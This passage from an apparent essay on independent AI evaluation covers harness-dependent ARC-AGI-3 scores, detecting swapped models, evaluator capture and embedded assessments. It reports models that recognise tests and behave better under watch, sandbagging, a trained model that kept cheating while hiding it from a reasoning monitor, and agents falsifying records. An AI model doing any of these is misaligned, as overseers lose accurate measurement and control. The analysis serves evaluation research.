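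Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned the work, which appeared in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the standard in the laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment and the driving conditions couldn't easily explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

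Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California regulators retested the recalled cars and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception 16 months after the road study, and only when regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year without an explanation. In 2016 it agreed to a US settlement of up to $14.7 billion, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties.

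The software worked because the official test looked nothing like ordinary driving. The researchers exposed it by measuring the same car in both settings, without the source code or the company's cooperation. An evaluator could likewise compare an AI system's behaviour in the official test with its behaviour in the product that ordinary customers use.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A difference in configuration can be legitimate and still mislead readers. ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's benchmarks, puts a system into simple games without instructions. The system has to discover the rules and the goal, and it scores more if it needs few actions compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model under two harnesses. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run:

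| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part with a summary.

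OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the case for these settings with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retained reasoning and compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

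These settings would probably pass SPEC's test for a legitimate optimisation, because they help with long tasks in general and OpenAI both uses them in its own products and recommends them to developers. The higher score may even be the better guide for anyone deciding whether to use Astra in those products.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. The model has to decide what to remember, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with clear labels. With the Provider Adapter, it also can't see the preserved reasoning, so it can't review everything the model relied on.

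Both scores are accurate, but comparing different models' scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55. The other 37 points come from changing Astra's harness and reasoning effort.

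The effect may not be specific to OpenAI. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* claims that another harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than a result ARC Prize has verified.

SPEC has long published two kinds of score. For a "base" score, the tester compiles all the programs with the same settings. For an optional "peak" score, the tester may tune each program separately. The repair test's evaluator could likewise run every system in a common harness and then let each company supply its own harness, provided that customers can get it too.

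In either case, readers need to know the test settings, but reports usually omit some of them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the limit on output length. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may be honest errors, but nobody can tell which without the settings.

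### Detecting a swapped model

Customers who send requests to a company's servers can't see which model answers. To save money, the company could replace the tested model with a smaller one or with a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely.

Repeating the original test is a weak way to detect this. The repair test's evaluator has only 190 tasks, but it would need an independent sample of about 1,400 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, for example, a fall from 70% to 65%.

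Comparing the text of the answers works better, because two models with the same score still phrase things differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed such a method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024):

1. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model on a set of prompts and saves several answers to each.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the commercial service.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are within each group and between the two groups.
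4. The program shuffles the answers between the groups many times to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical altered model 77% of the time. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released, so their customers weren't getting quite the model named. The mismatch doesn't prove deception, since a provider may quantise a model or change its settings for ordinary reasons.

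When a model's weights are secret, the evaluator has no trusted copy. The evaluator can save the model's answers during the official test and compare the public product's answers with them. This shows whether the product has changed since the test, but a company that uses the specially prepared version for both the test and the product will pass until it switches the product to a different version.

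A company can also hide a swap by using the cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for one request in ten, the average difference between the two groups of answers shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the tester needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests of the text alone have difficulty detecting quantised copies of a model and requests split between models.

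### Proving which model produced a score

A cryptographic proof could replace these statistical checks. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to specific model weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights gave those answers but reveals nothing else about the weights. South, Camuto and colleagues applied this idea to benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). If the company later attached similar proofs to its product's answers, customers could confirm that they were using the tested model.

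Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second. Suppose each 15-minute proof covers 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens on a repair would need 50 proofs, or 12.5 hours. All 190 tasks would take about 99 days on one machine, and the leading models are much larger.

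Repeating a random sample of the calculations takes far less computing. If a company had used a different model for 10% of its answers, an auditor who recomputed 30 answers at random would have a 96% chance of including at least one from that model. The auditor would need access to the original model's weights, perhaps inside a secure enclave, and would have to allow for tiny rounding differences between computers.

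Proofs and recomputation can verify a score that is still misleading. A company can prove that a model really did score 90%, even if the model was trained on stolen questions. The proof must also cover the settings and the harness, since the Astra results show how much these can change a score. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its weights are the same during the test and in ordinary use, so the proof will not reveal the difference.

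### Models that recognise a test

Language models can recognize a test from clues such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a situation that seems designed to tempt them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for human readers.

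Later models have made this a practical obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review commissioned by governments, says that models more often distinguish tests from real use and that safety testing before release has become harder. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that the evaluator Apollo Research saw no egregious misbehaviour in an early version. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think its results could provide much evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

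Recognising a test corrupts the result only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such a change in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers weakened internal activity patterns that they associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it noticed the test, although the intervention may have had other effects too.

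A simple model shows how large the error could be. Let *b* be the rate of misbehaviour when the model doesn't recognise a test, *a* the rate when it does, and *r* the share of tests it recognises. The evaluator then measures

*m* = *b* − *r*(*b* − *a*).

If a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary sessions but only 2% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 60% of tests, the evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.2%, about half the real rate.

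Making the test more realistic can help the evaluator estimate the real rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognises only 20% of the realistic tests, the measured rate rises to 8.4%. Extending a straight line through the two results to zero recognition gives an estimate of 10%. This works only if the evaluator knows how often the model recognises each test, and if the changes didn't also make misbehaviour easier or more tempting. Counting how often the model writes that it is being tested gives a minimum for recognition, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

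A model that recognizes a test can also score lower on it. It might hide a dangerous ability because it expects a high score to bring restrictions or retraining. The evaluator would then underestimate what the model can do for someone who gets it to try.

### Realistic tests, retests and monitoring

The closest equivalent of a road test is to replay requests from real use with the new model. The repair test's evaluator could ask willing customers for faults they had asked an AI system to fix, remove confidential details and rebuild the surrounding files. Such tasks contain fewer artificial clues, but they take more work to prepare and seldom include rare, dangerous situations. An evaluator also can't let an agent send real payments or attack a real server, so these need substitutes, which the model may recognize as fake.

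An unannounced retest is probably the best-value way to detect differences that the company itself creates. The evaluator opens an ordinary account, pays the normal price and gives the product new tasks similar to the original ones. It shouldn't reuse the old tasks or its known accounts, since the company could recognise either and send those requests to the special version. A large difference in scores would justify a full investigation. The evaluator should run the retest with the settings from the official test, to show whether the model has changed, and again with the product's normal settings, to show what customers get.

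A retest shows only how the product behaves on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release would trigger a new review, and automated monitoring would watch for smaller changes in the service's behaviour.

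The repair test's evaluator could send the product the same few dozen prompts every day and compare the answers with saved ones. It would have to choose the alarm threshold carefully. A daily check with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 18 false alarms a year, and the staff would soon ignore the alarms. With a 0.1% chance, they could expect a false alarm about once every three years, but a small change might take longer to detect.

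Many silent changes will be harmless or even improvements, such as security fixes. A rule that froze the product after every test would delay these improvements. A better rule would require the company to give each changed version its own label and let the evaluator decide whether the old score still applies. The main purpose of monitoring would then be to find undeclared changes.

### Whether penalties can work on a model

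A company considering a special version can compare the gain with the expected penalty. If the version would bring in $10 million of extra profit and a retest would expose it one time in five, cheating is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $50 million. Losing a place on a leaderboard rarely costs that much. Volkswagen's penalties were large enough to matter, but they didn't prevent the fraud, presumably because the people responsible thought they wouldn't be caught. More frequent retests may therefore deter companies better than larger fines.

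A model has no money to lose and won't suffer if its score is withdrawn. Its developer can come closest to punishing it by penalising the behaviour in training, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training against covert rule-breaking cut its rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But after the training, the model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

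Punishing a model or threatening it with inspection can also lead it to hide or falsify the evidence that inspectors need. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it whenever it wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. Under strong pressure, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected a strict check tried to falsify their records.

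Evaluators should therefore penalise the company and base the penalty on the difference in behaviour. A rule about purpose, like the TPC's, fits badly because the company may never have wanted its model to treat tests differently. MLPerf's ban on behaving differently for benchmarks applies whether an engineer wrote code to detect the benchmark or the model learned to detect it. Although nobody can stop a capable model from noticing clues that it is being tested, evaluators can measure whether it acts on them and withdraw the score if it does.

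This gives the developer a reason to look for the problem before the evaluator finds it, but also a reason to suppress the visible signs, for example by training the model not to mention tests. The evaluator should ask how the developer trained the model on this point, and give little weight to the model's silence about tests if the developer rewarded it. For a test of dangerous abilities, withdrawing a low score isn't enough, since the model may be more dangerous than it appeared. The evaluator should report that it couldn't establish the model's limits, and whoever decides on the release should not treat that as a pass.

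## How evaluators come to depend on the companies they test

An evaluator can more easily admit that a test couldn't establish a model's limits if it doesn't need the company's goodwill. Most evaluators need something from the companies they test, such as fees, access to the next model or permission to publish. A company can influence an evaluator through any of these without mentioning them.

### What counts as capture

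Capture can affect what evaluators test, how hard they look for problems and what they publish. The repair test's evaluator might leave out database faults because a client's system handles them badly, or move an embarrassing finding to an appendix.

An evaluator's choice of how hard to look leaves the least evidence. Suppose a system deletes files without permission in 1 session out of 100. An evaluator that watches 300 sessions has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, but one that stops after 50 has only a 39% chance. If the evaluator that stops early sees no unauthorised deletions, it can truthfully report that it found none.

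An evaluator can be captured without taking a bribe or knowingly agreeing to produce a particular result. Its staff may learn which findings lead to weeks of argument and stop looking for them.

Ordinary cooperation is hard to separate from capture. A company has to explain how to run its model, and it may rightly point out that the evaluator misread a log. But companies have little reason to point out mistakes that flatter them. Suppose a draft report contains five errors that hurt the company and five that help it. If the company mentions only the errors that hurt it, and the evaluator corrects only those, the report will be biased in the company's favor even though every correction was accurate. The evaluator can avoid this by having its own staff look for errors in both directions.

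An evaluator is captured if it acts differently than it would with nothing to gain or lose from the company it tests. It can therefore depend on a company without being captured. Nobody can directly observe how it would have acted without that stake, so researchers look for patterns, such as milder verdicts for clients that pay more.

### Fees and free access

Direct payment is the most obvious source of dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic pays for this work, according to CNBC (2026). Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out, so a harsh report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. Neither company's press release mentioned this conflict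 of interest. No public evidence shows that it has affected a finding.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares such arrangements with Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron. Andersen audited Enron's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees. In Koivula and Tlaie's view, it ignored signs of fraud to avoid losing a valuable client.

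METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it investigated the Hugging Face incident without a fee. In August 2026, it announced that it had secured about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because commitments may cover several years, but they show that a well-known evaluator can raise large sums without charging the companies it tests.

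Commercial evaluators are growing. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks for particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. An evaluator with investors has to find paying customers, and if those customers are AI companies, a reputation for harsh reports may reduce its sales. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, told CNBC that evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff".

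An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to the companies' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free use of AI products and the chance to work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. An AI company can withdraw either and lose little.

Companies also decide how long a test lasts. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms.

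SecureBio had too little time for its test, so it narrowed its assessment and disclosed the lack of time, which let readers give the result less weight. A short test like this doesn't prove that an evaluator has been captured. SecureBio would have been captured if it had kept quiet about the lack of time to secure an invitation to test the next model.

### Control over the report

A company has good reasons to read a report before publication. The report might describe an unrepaired security hole that attackers could use, or include trade secrets by mistake. In its published principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). But a company can also use a delay to keep bad news from the public until after a launch.

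Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, began working at OpenAI in November 2026. The terms of that work show how a company can limit what an evaluator reports. According to Apollo's summary of the agreement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

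The agreement treats conversations with staff more strictly. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored an alarm. Apollo can publish this only if it can verify it independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers might not learn what was left out.

An evaluator may also censor itself. If its staff expect a long dispute over a sentence, they may leave it out of the first draft, so nobody has to ask them to delete it.

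### Shares, jobs and shared circles

Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. A staff member who writes a critical report on their former employer could then lower the value of their own shares. Staff may also hope to work for a company they test.

Credit ratings offer good evidence that evaluators can favor their future employers. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied rating analysts who later went to work for a company they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of the other companies they covered, so general optimism can't explain the result.

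An organisation that could be worth billions to a company it tests also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company. According to a press report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down, which suggests that it values its independence, and later became one of OpenAI's evaluators.

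Friendship can influence judgement even when no money is at stake. METR disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably met during their careers. In a field of a few dozen organisations, an evaluator that excluded everyone with a personal connection might have few qualified staff left.

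People who work together come to share assumptions. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" and argues that before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators deferred to bankers partly because they admired them and saw the world in similar ways. An AI evaluator might similarly accept a company's view that a certain rate of misbehaviour is normal. But talking to a company's staff could also make an evaluator more critical, because AI companies employ safety researchers who are worried about their own employer's products.

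### Who sets the questions

A company that chooses what gets tested can influence an evaluator's findings without altering any results. The repair test's sponsor might pay for tests on web programs but not on databases, where its system often fails. The evaluator could do excellent work and publish everything, yet never discover the weakness.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public learns. They say this is true whether a company pays for an evaluation or only permits it, because evaluators need data, logs and access that only the company has.

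OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company's approach as less restrictive, with outside teams applying their own methods in open-ended tests. Being free to choose a method is valuable, but it doesn't help evaluators who can't access the part of the company where the problem lies.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings provide the best evidence on whether payment changes an evaluator's judgement. A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they switched to charging the borrowers that issue the bonds.

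Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used this gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's rating of the same bond, before and after 1974, to account for changes in the economy and in the quality of new bonds. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period they studied, so a change in the difference between the two ratings was likely to come from S&P's new way of charging.

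When investors paid S&P for ratings, it rated bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After issuers began paying instead, S&P's average ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had the most reason to please the issuer, either because it expected high fees or because the bond was of lower quality. If S&P had become less strict in general, its other ratings would have risen too.

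The study covers only one change at one agency, and higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since S&P could have been too strict before. But the pattern across bonds is what we would expect if payment influenced S&P's judgement, even though S&P was a long-established agency with a reputation to lose.

This pressure is probably stronger for AI evaluators than for rating agencies. A rating agency with 1,000 equally valuable clients loses 0.1% of its income when one leaves, while an evaluator with five loses 20%. Investors can also check credit ratings against whether borrowers eventually repay their debts. But a year without incidents doesn't show that an evaluator was right to call an AI system safe, because the company may have been lucky.

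No comparable before-and-after study exists for AI evaluation. Dave and colleagues, who simulated a market of AI companies, say it is hard to determine from theory or existing data how evaluators' independence affects the market. Their simulation isn't strong evidence either, because they ran it only a few times with language models playing the companies, and they use those runs mainly to see how the simulated actors reason.

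### Whether competition makes evaluators stricter

If one evaluator becomes too lenient, customers could turn to a stricter rival, but the evidence from credit ratings is mixed on whether competition helps. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, whose market share varied between industries. Where Fitch gained ground, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang questioned this result in 2015, when they found no sign that Fitch's growth inflated ratings after allowing for other differences between the industries.

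In two other cases, a new competitor seems to have helped. S&P began rating insurance companies in a market that one agency, A.M. Best, had dominated. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating, which let stronger insurers prove their quality. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating it too.

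The effect of competition probably depends on what customers want from the new evaluator. Egan-Jones had to satisfy investors, who lose money if a rating is too high. The stronger insurers wanted a demanding rating because it would set them apart. A weak borrower is more likely to look for a lenient agency.

A borrower that publishes only its best rating gains from having more agencies to choose from, even if all of them are honest. It benefits from luck, as a company does when it picks the best of many versions on Arena. With three unbiased agencies whose errors are independent, the published rating would be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. An AI company that could collect several safety reports and publish only the best would have the same advantage, and more evaluators would then make the published result less reliable.

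### Pressure inside the World Bank

An evaluator can also face pressure from its own managers. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made running a company. Governments advertised improvements in their rank and planned reforms to raise it. The Bank also lent money to many of these governments and relied on others for capital.

In September 2021, the law firm WilmerHale published an inquiry into altered data in two editions of the World Bank's Doing Business report. In a draft of the 2018 edition, China had fallen from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the country's position, and the Bank's leaders were seeking a capital increase that required China's support. The inquiry found that senior managers pressured the team that produced the ranking. The team reviewed China's data and changed several inputs, and the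 published report put China back in 78th place.

WilmerHale found that some of this pressure came from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. She denied doing anything improper. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by 2021, reviewed the matter, and its board decided the evidence didn't conclusively show that she had played an improper role. WilmerHale also found that staff had changed Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, which helped the country replace Jordan as the most improved economy.

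The Bank ended the ranking the day it released the inquiry. A separate panel of economists criticised the Bank for scoring governments while accepting payment to coach them on raising their scores.

China didn't have to pay for a better rank, and the staff who changed the data had no obvious personal gain. The pressure worked because the ranking team belonged to an organisation with other interests. An AI evaluator inside a consulting firm or a university could be in a similar position if its parent organisation wanted an AI company's business or donations.

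The 2018 edition appeared in October 2017, but nobody reported the alterations through the Bank's internal channels until June 2020. Outsiders could see the published scores but not the earlier drafts.

### Pledges to bring evaluators inside

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, where they would work alongside its staff and see far more than outsiders who test a finished model. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching promise the same day and spoke of "employee-like access". Within days, Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture.

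Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should pay them. It said it would pay Accenture itself because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money for trials of embedded evaluation.

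Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni and Korbak linked the dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked confidential information, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak's account. He had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak suspected another reason,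 his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. It added that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

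The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee who thinks a disclosure is part of his job may still break a company rule. OpenAI said it didn't think a public exchange would be productive, but it could give the evidence to a neutral investigator without publishing it.

The dismissals can affect evaluators whichever account is true. Employees know which tests failed and which alarms the company ignored, and evaluators may never hear about these if employees think talking is risky. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak, but he is a party to the dispute, and nobody has independently measured how common this fear is. Clear written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would reduce the fear and protect real secrets.

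### OpenAI's first embedded evaluators

Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That didn't happen, at least not completely. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that METR would be one of four outside groups working inside it:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
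| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor for it | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow human intentions | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

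According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one agreed, and OpenAI acknowledged the smaller scope in a footnote. In many cases, OpenAI also approves the members of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it describes come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

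Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. She told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

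Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse training runs to help OpenAI find and fix problems. This work may make the models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent verdict on OpenAI.

Apollo's position shows why it helps to consider each of an evaluator's choices separately. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to explain the limits of its work essential, and the group has used that right. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.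 Transluce likewise said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

An evaluator that criticises its host in public has kept control of what it publishes. But Apollo accepted terms that it considered inadequate, so OpenAI's preferences affected what it tested. Apollo may reasonably have decided that a narrow study was better than none. The result is evidence only about the part of OpenAI's work that Apollo examined.

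### Whether close access produces better evidence

Supporters of embedding argue that evaluators who keep their distance miss too much. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. METR's investigation supports this argument. Without OpenAI's internal records, its researchers couldn't have counted the agents involved or read the messages they exchanged. The researchers also published findings embarrassing to OpenAI.

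Embedded evaluators might not have the same success in a routine evaluation. The attack was already public when METR arrived, so OpenAI had a strong reason to let outsiders explain it. If an embedded evaluator finds a problem nobody else knows about, the company could still keep it quiet.

An embedded evaluator may find more faults than an outside one but publish a smaller share of them. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 40% of serious faults and publishes 95% of those, so the public learns of 38% of all serious faults. If an embedded evaluator finds 80% and publishes 70% of those, the public learns of 56%. If it publishes only 45%, the public learns of 36%, slightly less than with the outside evaluator.

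Embedding can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes an evaluator somewhat less independent. The company may also fix faults that the evaluator reports only in private. But readers can't see what share of its findings an evaluator publishes, and they may trust a clean report more if they know the evaluator worked inside the company. If the evaluator has withheld a fault, that trust makes the report more misleading.

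### Whether reputation restrains evaluators

The other main defence of close relationships is that an evaluator's business depends on its credibility, so it would be foolish to risk that for one client. Some evidence from credit ratings supports this. Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison (2003) reasoned that if agencies delayed downgrades to please issuers, bond prices should fall well before the downgrades. They found little sign of such delays and concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest.

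Jiang, Stanford and Xie's results conflict with Covitz and Harrison's, but the studies measure different things. Covitz and Harrison looked at the timing of changes to existing ratings, when investors are watching a troubled borrower. Jiang and colleagues compared rating levels, where a small favour is harder to notice. Concern for reputation may discourage obvious favours more than subtle ones.

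The strength of this restraint depends on how likely discovery is and how much of the evaluator's income comes from one client. Let *s* be the client's share of income, *q* the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report, and *d* the chance that someone discovers a softened one. If discovery would destroy the evaluator's whole business, softening the report pays when

*d* < *q* × *s*.

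In the earlier example, the client paid for a third of the evaluator's work. If a harsh report adds a 20% chance of losing that client, softening the report is profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below about 6.7%. With 30 equal clients instead of three, the threshold falls to about 0.7%. The calculation assumes that the evaluator cares only about money, which is unfair to many people who do this work.

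Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet reached a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in *Rating the Raters* (2009). In their model, reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating the complex products it might be tempted to overrate. An agency with a very good reputation may exploit it by inflating ratings, because investors are slow to become suspicious.

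The risk of losing its whole business didn't stop Arthur Andersen from failing as Enron's auditor, and the firm collapsed in 2002 after the scandal. Andersen also had thousands of other clients, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't spread its income or access nearly as widely.

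## Rules that keep evaluators independent

If reputation can't restrain an evaluator that depends on a few AI companies, rules about who chooses and pays it might. The best evidence that such rules work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the rules for a random half of the factories in their study and checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

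### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator.

Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly $800 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. At such low prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

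The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers picked an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover a proper audit.
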